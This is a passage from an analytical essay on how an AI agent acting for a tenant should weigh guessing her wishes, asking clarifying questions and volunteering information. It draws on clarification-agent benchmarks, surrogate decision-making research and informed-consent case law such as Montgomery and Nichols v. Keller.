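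Accuracy also depends on where the principal lives. In the same test, average accuracy fell from 66% on federal questions to 57% on local ones. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) put 100 everyday problems in housing, employment, family law, crime and traffic to three leading models from late 2024, setting each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers compared the models' summaries with the law. The rate of false statements differed significantly between the cities, so an agent that is accurate for a tenant in Los Angeles may be less accurate for one in London. In one example, a Los Angeles tenant had waited 45 days for her deposit, and the model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited the wrong subsection.

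Curran and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and found that the more often it repeated the same answer word for word, the less likely that answer was to be false. An agent could use this to decide when to check its own answers about the law.

Once an agent has the rule, it must apply it. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), leading models scored 100% on two requirements for British citizenship, the "Life in the UK" test and the English-language rule. The small model GPT-5-nano scored only 48.8% on the language rule, which an applicant can satisfy by several routes. The paper found leading models weak on chains of exceptions, where an exception to a rule has its own exceptions. Programmers can avoid some of these errors by writing the rules in formal logic and having a conventional program apply them. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) reports that such a system for New York rental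 law was right in all of its developers' tests. Because someone must encode the law and keep it up to date, this approach suits a deposit scheme better than an agent that might face any legal problem.

Noticing a missing fact may be the hardest step. In an example from *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026), a tenant says that her landlord will not repair the heating, but not where she lives. An answer that she generally has 30 days to file a claim fails the paper's test, because any deadline would depend on her jurisdiction. A flat refusal to discuss housing law also falls short, because it does not help her.

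Many missing facts are known only to the principal. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) tested agents that had to question people to decide which of several overlapping benefits they could claim. The best agent achieved an F1 score of 55.6 out of 100, a measure that combines the share of its positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but no improvement would let an agent deduce the size of someone's household if nothing in her records shows it.

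A moderately accurate search may be barely worth acting on. In the tenant example, an agent that looked up the law and then decided alone gained 60 if its search was always right. Suppose the search is right with probability a, whether or not she has a claim. When she has no claim, a correct result lets the agent accept, which contributes 60a. When she has one, a wrong result leads the agent to accept at an average loss of 200. Since she has a claim in eight cases out of ten, this subtracts 160(1 − a). The total is

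60a − 160(1 − a) = 220a − 160

The search has positive value only if a is above about 73%. If Gemini's 78% is a rough guide, the search would be worth about 12, and at the volunteers' 93% it would be worth about 44. The agent can raise a by reading more carefully, but better legal research would not help it learn whether she wants a dispute.

### Guessing for patients who cannot answer

Doctors have long dealt with a harsher version of this problem, in which the patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and cannot say what she wants. In many countries, a surrogate (usually a relative) must then use substituted judgement, which means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the question of what she would have chosen in these circumstances from the moral claim that the surrogate ought to choose the same. The main alternative is the best-interests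 standard, under which the surrogate chooses whatever most promotes the patient's overall well-being, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains.

To test surrogates' accuracy, researchers typically describe a hypothetical illness to a patient who can still decide, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, and prior discussion of the patient's wishes did not significantly improve their accuracy.

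*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports that a later review of dementia studies found a median surrogate accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. One study in the review, with 50 pairs, did find that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes were more accurate, so the value of such conversations remains uncertain.

Even a high accuracy rate can be weak evidence that someone knows what another person wants. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports that surrogates were 96% accurate in predicting whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered yes would have done slightly better. Across four scenarios, surrogates agreed with patients 76.5% of the time, which was very little more than chance would produce. Anyone who judges an agent's guesses should likewise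 compare them with what the agent could have achieved knowing nothing about the principal.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a statistical model to predict patients' treatment preferences. The model would use large surveys to link these preferences to characteristics such as age, education and religion, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a prototype built with data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. The prototype's accuracy reached 70.6%, about the same as a typical surrogate's.

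Language models are about as accurate. Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of patients' choices after seeing a sample of their earlier ones. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off. If the tenant's agent guessed about as accurately as relatives, statistical models and language models do, acting on its guess would be only about as good as waiting. Medical choices differ from deposit disputes, but these figures give little reason to expect the agent to predict what she wants much more accurately.

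Many ethicists object to the predictors for reasons besides accuracy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes the view that treating someone according to the preferences of people of her age and income threatens her autonomy, because the decision should reflect her own values. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection with a language model that would learn from the patient's own data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* replies that nobody needs a simulation of the patient if her data clearly show what she wanted, and that the simulation has nothing reliable to learn from if they do not.

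The dilemma is less damaging if evidence comes in degrees. A patient's records may contain many weak hints that no relative has time to read, and a model might combine them into a useful estimate. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that developers must test whether it can. They also accept that nobody can ever fully verify a prediction, because the patient may die or never recover, and even if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. They argue that this is equally true of relatives' guesses, so the fair test is which method does better in hypothetical scenarios.

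Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who helped build the Swiss prototype, are also critics. They argue that respecting a patient requires understanding her reasons, and that a prediction might be correct without that understanding. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understanding" means, and that some preferences may not come from reasoning at all.

It is not even obvious what a model should learn to predict. A BMJ blog post describes a team that planned a predictor for decisions about resuscitation. The team could have trained it on the instruction in the patient's file, on what the patient would have wanted, or on what the patient and doctor would probably have agreed. The instructions on file are the easiest to collect, but they reflect more than patients' preferences. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate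 orders, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A model trained on these records could predict that a patient wants resuscitation when the lack of an order reflects mistrust of hospitals.

The surrogates who now make these decisions are open to help. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of such predictors, but surrogates also thought the decision should rest with them rather than with the patient's predicted preferences.

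Substituted judgement justifies guessing what a patient wants because the patient cannot speak. Because the tenant can speak, medicine gives only limited support to an agent that guesses in order to spare someone a question. A proposal by Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style, reported by Earp and colleagues, fits the tenant better. A predictor could draft a patient's advance instructions, which the patient would approve or correct while she was still able to. The tenant's agent could likewise use its guess to draft a reply to the landlord and leave the decision to her.

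### Choices made in ignorance

The main objection to inference, which Kim raised about workers who never bargained for job security, is that a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person knew she had. Participants in the lottery experiment could see every prize and probability, but the tenant could not see all her options when she made her past choices. Suppose she let an unfair deduction go at the end of her last tenancy because she had never heard of the dispute service. An agent that learned from this would conclude that she dislikes disputes and accept the new offer for her, and she would lose money again.

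Defenders of inference can reply that the agent should model the tenant's ignorance, much as Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit allows for a person who is still learning what she likes. Suppose the agent starts with even odds that she is willing to dispute, and that a willing tenant who knows about the service always uses it, while an unwilling tenant never does. If the agent assumes that she knew about the service, it will conclude from her earlier silence that she is unwilling, and accepting the new offer will seem worth 300.

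Suppose the agent puts the chance that she did not know at 46%, the figure from Generation Rent's survey. A tenant willing to dispute would then have stayed silent 46% of the time, and an unwilling one always. The probability that she is willing becomes 0.46/(0.46 + 1), or about 31.5%. If the agent has confirmed that her present claim is valid, accepting is worth 0.315 × (−700) + 0.685 × 300 = −15, so it should wait. If it had ignored the chance that she did not know, the same history would have led it to accept.

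With this correction, the more likely it is that she did not know her rights, the less her history shows about her wishes. If she certainly did not know, the odds stay even. The agent could look at the choices of tenants who do know the law, but those tenants, like the day labourers who knew employment law, may have been more discontented to begin with. The agent would do better to look for signs of what she knew at the time. If her old emails show that she had read about the dispute service and dropped the matter anyway, her silence is good evidence that she would rather let the money go.

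## The case for asking the principal

Asking the tenant what she wants could take a minute, which is far less work than searching her old emails for hints. She may not have a ready answer, but nobody else can give a better one. She also knows facts that aren't in any record, such as whether the carpet was already stained when she moved in.

The agent needs her permission as well as a correct guess about her wishes, because the deposit is hers. If a friend sold her car without asking, she could reasonably object even if she had been about to sell it at the same price.

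Answering a question also takes the principal only a minute, and it might prevent a bad settlement that could cost her several hundred pounds and be hard to reopen. The agent still shouldn't ask about everything, so it needs a way to estimate an answer's value.

### What a question is worth

The value of a question is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now, minus the cost of asking:

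V(q) = E[max E(U(a) | answer)] − max E(U(a)) − c

Here U(a) is the utility of action a, each "max" picks the best available action, the outer E averages over the answers she might give, and c is the burden of the question q.

Suppose the tenant's new flat needs a washing machine, and she has told her agent only to buy a good one. The agent considers three preferences she might have and three machines, with the following invented payoffs:

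| | She wants a low price (50%) | She needs it this week (30%) | She wants a quiet one (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap machine | 100 | 20 | 40 | 64 |
| Fast delivery | 60 | 100 | 30 | 66 |
| Quiet machine | 50 | 10 | 100 | 48 |

Without asking, the agent would buy the machine with fast delivery, for an expected value of 66. If it asks "Do you need it this week?", it will buy that machine after a yes and the cheap one after a no. This raises the expected value to 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88, a gain of 22. Asking whether price matters most would raise it to 86, and asking whether she minds noise would raise it to 80. The agent should therefore ask about the delivery date if interrupting her would reduce the value by less than 22. After a no, a second question about noise would add about 17.

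Many systems instead pick the question with the most information gain, which is the amount of uncertainty the answer removes. They would ask about price, because its two answers are equally likely. With either question, the agent would buy the wrong machine only if she wants a quiet one. In that case, it would buy the fast machine after asking about price and the cheap one after asking the other question, and the cheap one would suit her slightly better. Information gain ignores this difference because it doesn't measure how bad each mistake is.

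If asking a question takes no time or effort, its value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer and act as it would have without asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for cases in which the question changes only what the agent knows, not its options.

This seems to contradict the off-switch calculation, in which asking the tenant "shall I accept?" did worse than waiting. But the agent there obeyed her answer, while here it treats the answer as evidence. If she would say yes whatever her wishes were, the agent learns nothing from her yes and keeps waiting, so the question is useless but harmless. However, an agent that asks for permission and then disregards the reply has not really asked for permission. Respecting her authority means doing what she says, which serves her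 well only if the agent asks a question she is able to answer.

### Agents that calculate before they ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that applies the formula to requests in ordinary language. A language model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then proposes questions, predicts how a user with each of those intentions would reply, and estimates how much each question would improve its final action. It asks the best question if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts.

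ADAPT is a set of cooking tasks in a simulated home where the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users like those in the examples and 56% for new users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched the agent that always asked, though it needed about one-eleventh as many questions. Asking better questions therefore reduced the number needed, but some of the gain in accuracy came from knowing other users' preferences.

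On a second task, answering ambiguous factual questions, versions that pursued information gain or a fixed level of certainty were nearly as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. When users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered without asking first. That approach would work for buying a washing machine the tenant could return, but not for accepting a settlement she couldn't reopen. Giving an ordinary model more time to reason did not have the same effect. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

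Language models simulated all the users in these tests. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer, which is reassuring about that task but provides little evidence about tenants.

Stronger models also have trouble telling which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and left out facts that only a simulated operator knew. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while lookalikes with almost identical wording did not. In one task, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline mattered but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline did not. The models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the lookalikes. When they had to ask for the missing facts, 58–98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared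 with 5–28% when they had every fact from the start. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of the four, asked about 11 questions per task on most of the larger problems but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

The operators answered only questions about a specific object, so the models got no useful answer to "any other constraints?" A real tenant might answer an open question like that helpfully.

One of their examples shows a weakness in valuing questions one at a time. Learning of a 25-minute limit on rides did not change the best plan by itself, but it did once the other hidden facts were known. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it could skip a question whose answer is useful only when combined with another.

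Tang and colleagues also compared simulated people with real ones, which few researchers in this field do. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, using notes that told them the hidden facts. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, they rejected it or gave a hint without saying what was wrong in 43% of their replies. An ordinary simulated operator did this in only 7%. The researchers adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the participants before testing the four models. An agent tested only on talkative simulated users may therefore be poorly prepared for a tenant who writes only "no, not like that".

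### Asking her or checking the facts

An agent can waste a question by asking the wrong source. If the tenant's email already contains her tenancy agreement, asking her for the date on it is a nuisance. The agent should look up what she is entitled to and ask her what she prefers. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PROUR, a system that tries to choose between asking and looking up automatically.

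PROUR writes several interpretations of the user's goal and, for each, estimates how likely the agent would be to take each possible next step. The total uncertainty about the next step then splits into two parts. One is disagreement between the interpretations, and the other is the average uncertainty that remains within each. (Uncertainty here means entropy, which is zero when one step is certain and highest when all are equally likely.)

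Suppose the agent thinks "get it sorted out" could mean "get me the money quickly" or "get me everything I can". If the first clearly implies accepting the offer and the second clearly implies disputing it, the agent is unsure only about which one she meant, and it should ask her. If the agent would be equally unsure what to do under either meaning, because it doesn't know whether a scheme holds the deposit, it should look that up.

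Li and colleagues tested PROUR on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. They classified 19,022 moments in the conversations and found that 89% concerned facts about the world, such as the state of an order or the rules on refunds, and 11% concerned what the customer wanted. Customers in the simulation arrive with a definite goal, so the 11% figure would probably be higher for people who have not decided what they want.

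| What the agent could do | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither asking nor checking as a separate step | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Check facts only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| Ask the customer only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Choose between asking and checking (PROUR) | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

The strongest earlier method averaged 23.6%. These scores are low because the main agent was a small model, Qwen3-8B. With a stronger main agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, PROUR raised the average from 37% to 48%.

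In the shop, checking facts without asking the customer did no good. Similarly, when the tenant's agent did not know her wishes, it still waited after confirming that her claim was valid.

PROUR asks about the goal before it checks the facts, which is reasonable because the goal may determine which facts are relevant. For the tenant this is probably the wrong order, because a legal search is so much less burdensome than a question. PROUR's measure, like information gain, also ignores how much harm a mistake would do.

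### Preferences that appear during the task

The methods so far assume that the right question will bring out what the user wants. *ACCORD* (2026) tests agents on preferences that are harder to reach, using 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios with simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, performed best. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and cover the tasks the agent finished.

| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
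|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | A shoe size she forgot to mention | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | She would like a direct flight but could live without one | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | A colour that is out of stock, with a second choice to find | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | A feature she wants only once she hears that it exists | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Agents score well on flexible preferences partly because they earn some credit even when they miss one. Each model satisfied all of the user's preferences in fewer than 30% of scenarios. Telling the models to consider before each step whether they were unsure what the user wanted did not consistently improve results, and some weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns.

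The triggered preferences are the most relevant to the tenant. A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates will not mention them when the agent asks what she wants in a shoe, but she may want them once the agent describes a pair that has them. The simulated user in *ACCORD* behaves this way by design, because it must hide such a preference until the agent mentions the feature. A tenant who has never heard of a free dispute service could plausibly behave the same way.

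### How many questions people will put up with

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports an early study with eight people. One participant said that if checking every step were necessary, "I'd rather do it myself". But seven of the eight disliked agents that came back only at the end, by which point a mistake could have ruined every step after it.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the timing of checks that would save the user the most time. A check takes a few seconds, but skipping it risks an error that the user must later find and correct, and the agent must then redo every step that followed. Their method places checks to minimize the total expected time, so a reliable agent interrupts less often. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent both with these checks and with a single check at the end. They finished 13.5% faster on average with the extra checks,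 and 39 preferred working that way.

This is some of the best evidence that people welcome a few well-placed interruptions, because it comes from real people. But the method assumes that the user can recognise an error and that the agent can redo the work. If the agent can't undo an acceptance email to the landlord, it should check with the tenant before sending it, however reliable its earlier steps have been.

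People probably differ in how much they want to confirm an agent's actions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrefIx*, tested whether agents could infer this from a user's behaviour. Each simulated user was assigned a preference for how the agent should behave, such as asking her to approve every action, asking her to approve related actions together, or proceeding in silence. Agents that had seen an earlier conversation with the user matched her preference 18.5% better and gave her a 7.6% better experience overall, according to ratings by language models. Five volunteers' ratings of a sample agreed moderately well with the models' ratings. Agents can apparently learn how much confirmation a user wants, but the researchers assigned the preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how many people hold each one.

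Some evidence from programmers, whose coding agents often ask for permission, supports the worry that people stop reading frequent requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent had acted on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Because these were reports of problems, they do not show how common automatic approval is. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. An agent that learned from such clicks would wrongly treat approvals given out of fatigue as evidence of what the user prefers.

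Part of the problem is that the prompts contain too little information. Another 31 of the 290 reports involved requests that users could not properly judge. A request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. "Shall I accept the landlord's offer?" similarly leaves out what the tenant might be giving up. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that people who get a bare "Allow this action?" are essentially guessing. Some products let the user approve a whole plan instead of each step, which reduces the number of requests and gives her more information.

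Defenders of asking can fairly reply that these complaints are about bad questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model to ask only about things that affect a programming task and that a user could realistically know. A coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks whether the questions came from this model or from the much larger GPT-5, but the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, while GPT-5 asked 5.1. They also found that extra questions often didn't help and sometimes made results worse, because the answers cluttered the agent's instructions with irrelevant detail. A simulated user gave all the answers in this study too.

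The principal could also decide how often her agent may interrupt. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, propose that users set a budget for questions, though they have not tested the idea. A budget would protect the tenant's time, but the agent would have to save a question for the settlement instead of using them all to ask about washing machines.

### Questions she cannot answer

Even a short list of questions doesn't help if the principal doesn't know the answers. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared questions that users could plausibly answer with ones they could not, and found that the answerable ones tended to be about things a user can observe. For example, someone reporting a software fault can say which web address appears in the error message, but not what state the cache manager was in.

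Even natural-sounding questions often fail. In *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026), models could ask a simulated user one question before researching a topic, and about two times in three the answer added nothing they could use. For questions about location, this happened in 75–87% of cases, because many of the users had no location in mind. The models still asked them, in up to half of cases for Google's Gemini. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) attributes this sort of habit to models having no signal for how much uncertainty a question removes, so they favour safe, generic questions.

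*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) instructs a model to ask for clarification only if the user can settle the matter by saying what she means, without knowing the factual answer. Under this test, an agent may ask the tenant whether she would wait two months for more money, but not whether the deduction is lawful.

The test is slightly too strict for her case, because she also knows facts that bear on the law. She can't say whether a mark on the wall counts as ordinary wear, but she can say whether it was there when she moved in and whether she has a photograph. A good solicitor asks the client what happened and then works out the legal consequences. The agent should do the same, and it should treat "I don't know" as a normal answer and go back to the records.

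### Wording, and the conditional question

Her answer may also depend on how the agent words the question. Suppose it asks, "you'd rather avoid a dispute, wouldn't you?", and 95% of tenants who are unwilling to dispute would say yes, as would 80% of those who are willing. If the agent started with even odds that she was willing, a yes lowers the chance only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.95), or 46%. The agent has learned almost nothing, but it now has her apparent consent. If a neutral wording drew the same answer from 90% of the unwilling and only 20% of the willing, that answer would lower the chance to 18%.

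In principle, the formula for the value of a question accounts for leading wording, because an agent that can predict how people respond to each version will see that the leading one is nearly worthless. But REVOIR and similar systems get their predictions from a language model, and nobody has shown that those predictions are accurate for people in the tenant's position. (Separately, a leading question may be a form of manipulation.) The formula helps least if she has no settled preference to uncover, however the question is worded. An and colleagues suggest that an assistant should then stop asking and pick an option that is easy to reverse.

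The wording can also fix a problem with "shall I accept?", which is that her answer depends on both her willingness to dispute and her view of whether she has a valid claim. Suppose she is willing to dispute, and let p be the chance she gives herself of having a valid claim. With the payoffs used earlier, accepting is worth p × (−700) + (1 − p) × 300 = 300 − 1,000p to her, so she will say yes whenever p is below 30%. An unwilling tenant will say yes whatever she thinks of her chances, so the agent can't tell from a yes whether the tenant is willing to dispute.

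If the agent asks the principal, "If you were owed more, would you dispute it?", she can suppose that the claim is good and say what she would want without knowing any law. Her answer therefore doesn't depend on her estimate of p.

The question still has to be specific enough for her to picture the choice. "More" might mean £20 or three times the deposit, and a dispute might take a fortnight or several months. The agent could instead ask her what smallest extra sum would make an argument and a two-month wait worthwhile. If she says £200, it can apply that figure to whatever the search finds without interrupting her again. It could also ask her to approve a plan to check the law, open a dispute if she seems to be owed at least £200 more, and otherwise accept. She might feel differently about a guaranteed £200 and an even chance of £400, so the plan should also specify how strong the case has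 to be.

These questions make sense while the agent doesn't yet know the law. Once it has found that the landlord never protected the deposit, asking the tenant "if you were owed more" would hide the fact she most needs in order to answer.

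## The case for telling the principal before asking

Doctors, lawyers and trustees have long acted for people who know less than they do, and many courts have said that the expert should speak first. A person who has never heard of a risk or a right will not ask about it, so the expert must tell her before her consent can count for much.

On this view, the tenant's agent should check the law, tell her that the landlord seems never to have protected the deposit, and explain what that might be worth and what a dispute would involve, before asking what she wants to do. In the file-deletion game, too, a party who has heard everything relevant can safely decide alone. The legal cases also show how people behave when an expert waits for them to ask, which the game left out.

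### A patient who did not know what to ask

The leading British authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), about a birth in Scotland in 1999. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes and was just over five feet tall. Women with diabetes tend to have larger babies, and 9–10% of their births involve shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis after the head has come out. It is an emergency, although a single manoeuvre resolves about 70% of cases. When it happens, the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of brain damage or death is below 0.1%.

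Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, mentioned none of this. She thought the risk of serious harm was very small, and she told the court that if she warned every mother of such risks, "then everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she believed was not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size and whether she could deliver him. McLellan accepted this, but said that Montgomery had not asked about exact risks, and that she would have explained them if asked. During the birth the baby's shoulder got stuck, and for 12 minutes he got too little oxygen. He has cerebral palsy, which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

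The Scottish courts found for the health board. They followed *Sidaway*, a 1985 House of Lords decision under which a doctor had usually disclosed enough if a responsible body of doctors would have disclosed no more. A doctor also had to answer specific questions truthfully and fully, but the Scottish judges held that expressing a general worry did not count as asking one. Lord Diplock, one of the judges in *Sidaway*, had remarked that a judge, as "a highly educated man of experience", would naturally want to know about every risk, and that a doctor would no doubt tell any patient who asked. Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were GPs, but she never asked the specific question that her doctor would have had to answer.

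The UK Supreme Court reversed the decision. It adopted Lord Justice Sedley's remark in the earlier case *Wyatt v Curtis* that there is "something unreal about placing the onus of asking" on a patient who may not know that there is anything to ask about. Patients who already know more can more easily ask specific questions, so a duty to inform only those who ask is most useful to the patients who need it least. The judges added that nearly all patients feel somewhat intimidated by their doctors, and that courts would constantly have to make fine distinctions between a question and an expression of concern.

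If an AI agent answered all of the tenant's questions about deposits correctly but volunteered nothing, it would be following the rule that the court rejected, even though she might well praise its answers.

### Which facts the expert must volunteer

Under the new rule, a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure that a patient knows about the material risks of a recommended treatment and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The UK Supreme Court took the second part of this test from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker*, in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had an operation that carried a risk of blindness in the other.

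That second part may matter more for an AI agent than for a doctor. The tenant's emails may show that she is short of money this month, or that she faces eviction from her new flat and dreads another letter from a landlord. An agent that has read them has less excuse than a busy doctor for telling her only what the average tenant would want to know.

The judges refused to set a percentage, because the significance of a risk depends on its nature, its effect on the patient's life, what she hopes to gain from the treatment and the alternatives. *Wyatt v Curtis* concerned a risk of about 1% that a mother's chickenpox would seriously damage her baby's brain, and Sedley pointed out that a doctor might find this insubstantial when the mother would not. This flexibility leaves some uncertainty about where the duty stops. In a comment under Dorotheou's *Case Comment* (2015), one reader wondered whether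 a doctor must mention death before removing an ingrown toenail, since the chance is tiny but any reasonable person cares about dying. The court accepted that its rule would make lawsuits less predictable but thought that protecting patients justified this.

Information can be material even when its expected value to the decision is small. Suppose the agent has confirmed that the tenant has a valid claim, and that the chance she would want to dispute the offer is w. With the payoffs used earlier, accepting without telling her is worth −700w + 300(1 − w). Telling her and then asking is worth 300(1 − w) − c, where c is the burden of reading and replying. Telling is better by 700w − c. If the agent is 95% sure that she would let the money go, then w is 0.05 and telling gains 35 − c, so even a slightly burdensome message might not be worth sending. Under the *Montgomery* rule, the agent would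 have to tell her anyway, because a reasonable tenant would attach significance to being owed several hundred pounds, whatever she then did about it.

The two tests can give different answers because the court was protecting more than the patient's health. It based the duty on her right to decide which risks to run, and guessing her choice, even correctly, would bypass that right. Someone who cares only about results could object that most people would happily give up a formality to avoid an email. That seems right for small sums, but the legal rule also allows for it, since a reasonable person attaches little significance to a few pounds.

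The court allowed three exceptions. A doctor need not discuss risks with a patient who makes clear she would rather not hear about them. A doctor may also withhold a risk if she reasonably believes that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health. Finally, a doctor may act without a discussion in cases of necessity, such as when an unconscious patient needs urgent treatment. The judges warned doctors not to use the second exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise.

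An agent handling a deposit could rarely argue that the news would make the tenant ill, or that it had to answer the landlord's email before she looked at her phone. The exception for people who do not want to know is easier to justify, but "get it sorted out" is hardly a clear refusal to hear about a valuable claim. Although the instruction could mean "spare me the details", the tenant gave it before she had any reason to suspect that the details included such a claim.

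### The same duty for lawyers and pension funds

In *Nichols v. Keller* (1993), a California appeal court applied similar reasoning to lawyers. Warren Nichols, a boilermaker, was at work when, he was told, a piece of steel fell on his head. He went to a lawyer, Paul Fulfer, who had him sign a claim for workers' compensation and brought in another lawyer, Edward Keller, to pursue it. Workers' compensation, an insurance scheme for people injured at work, usually replaces any right to sue the employer but does not rule out suing someone else. Nichols might have had a claim against the general contractor that ran the site, and damages from such a lawsuit are often much larger than the compensation. Neither lawyer told him he might be able to sue. He learned this about a year and a half later, after he stopped at a union hall on the way home from a medical appointment and staff there sent him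 to another lawyer.

The court held that both lawyers should have advised him about his available remedies, including claims against third parties. Lawyers can foresee that a client will leave out facts, describe his problem in everyday words such as "disability", and never ask about remedies he has not heard of. The judges quoted a remark Louis Brandeis made a century earlier, before he became a Supreme Court justice. He said that even a mediocre physician can find the right drug for a patient who describes his ailment correctly, but that great physicians discover what their patients fail to tell them. An AI agent that gives good answers only to well-framed questions is like the mediocre physician.

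*Nichols v. Keller* also put limits on the duty. A lawyer need not mention every conceivable alternative, only those that could hurt the client if he overlooked them, and may restrict the job to one claim if he makes the restriction very clear. (The court did not decide whether Nichols had a good case against the contractor. It only allowed his lawsuit against the lawyers to go ahead.)

Trust law has an older version of the same rule. Under the Restatement (Second) of Trusts, a trustee must tell a beneficiary any important facts that the trustee knows she is unaware of and that she needs to protect herself when dealing with someone else. A tenant about to settle with her landlord is in this position. Federal courts in the United States have applied the rule to employee benefits, as the Sixth Circuit did in *Krohn v. Huron Memorial Hospital* (1999).

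Margaret Krohn, a hospital nurse, suffered a head injury in a car accident and never worked again. Within two weeks her husband asked a personnel assistant what benefits she could get. The assistant described the short-term scheme, which paid up to $200 a week for 26 weeks, and said that people injured in car accidents usually did better from their car insurance. She did not mention the hospital's long-term scheme, which would have paid 60% of Krohn's earnings, up to $3,000 a month, until she was 65. The Krohns chose the car insurance. It stopped after three years, and the long-term insurer then rejected her claim because she had filed it too late.

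The hospital argued that nobody had asked about long-term benefits, and that it had explained them to each nurse and handed out a booklet four years before the accident. The Sixth Circuit rejected both arguments. Krohn's husband had asked a general question and deserved a complete answer, and the booklet did not excuse an incomplete one. Even if the assistant sincerely believed what she said about car insurance, that did not excuse her leaving out the long-term benefits. The judges thought Krohn could probably have drawn the car insurance for three years and the long-term benefits for the next twenty.

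The judges also found another breach. Krohn's husband had returned a form headed as an application for disability benefits, and the assistant put it in a file because he said the couple were going to use the car insurance. The judges held that the hospital should have sent the form to the insurer or asked the couple what they meant by it.

In *Eddy v. Colonial Life*, one of the decisions that the Sixth Circuit followed, a man with HIV was losing his group health insurance. He had no right to "continue" the policy but did have a right to "convert" it, and the insurer told him only that he could not continue it. The appeal court held that the precision of his questions was irrelevant once he had made his predicament known. A language model should be able to meet this standard easily, since it can usually infer what a person is worried about even when she words her question badly.

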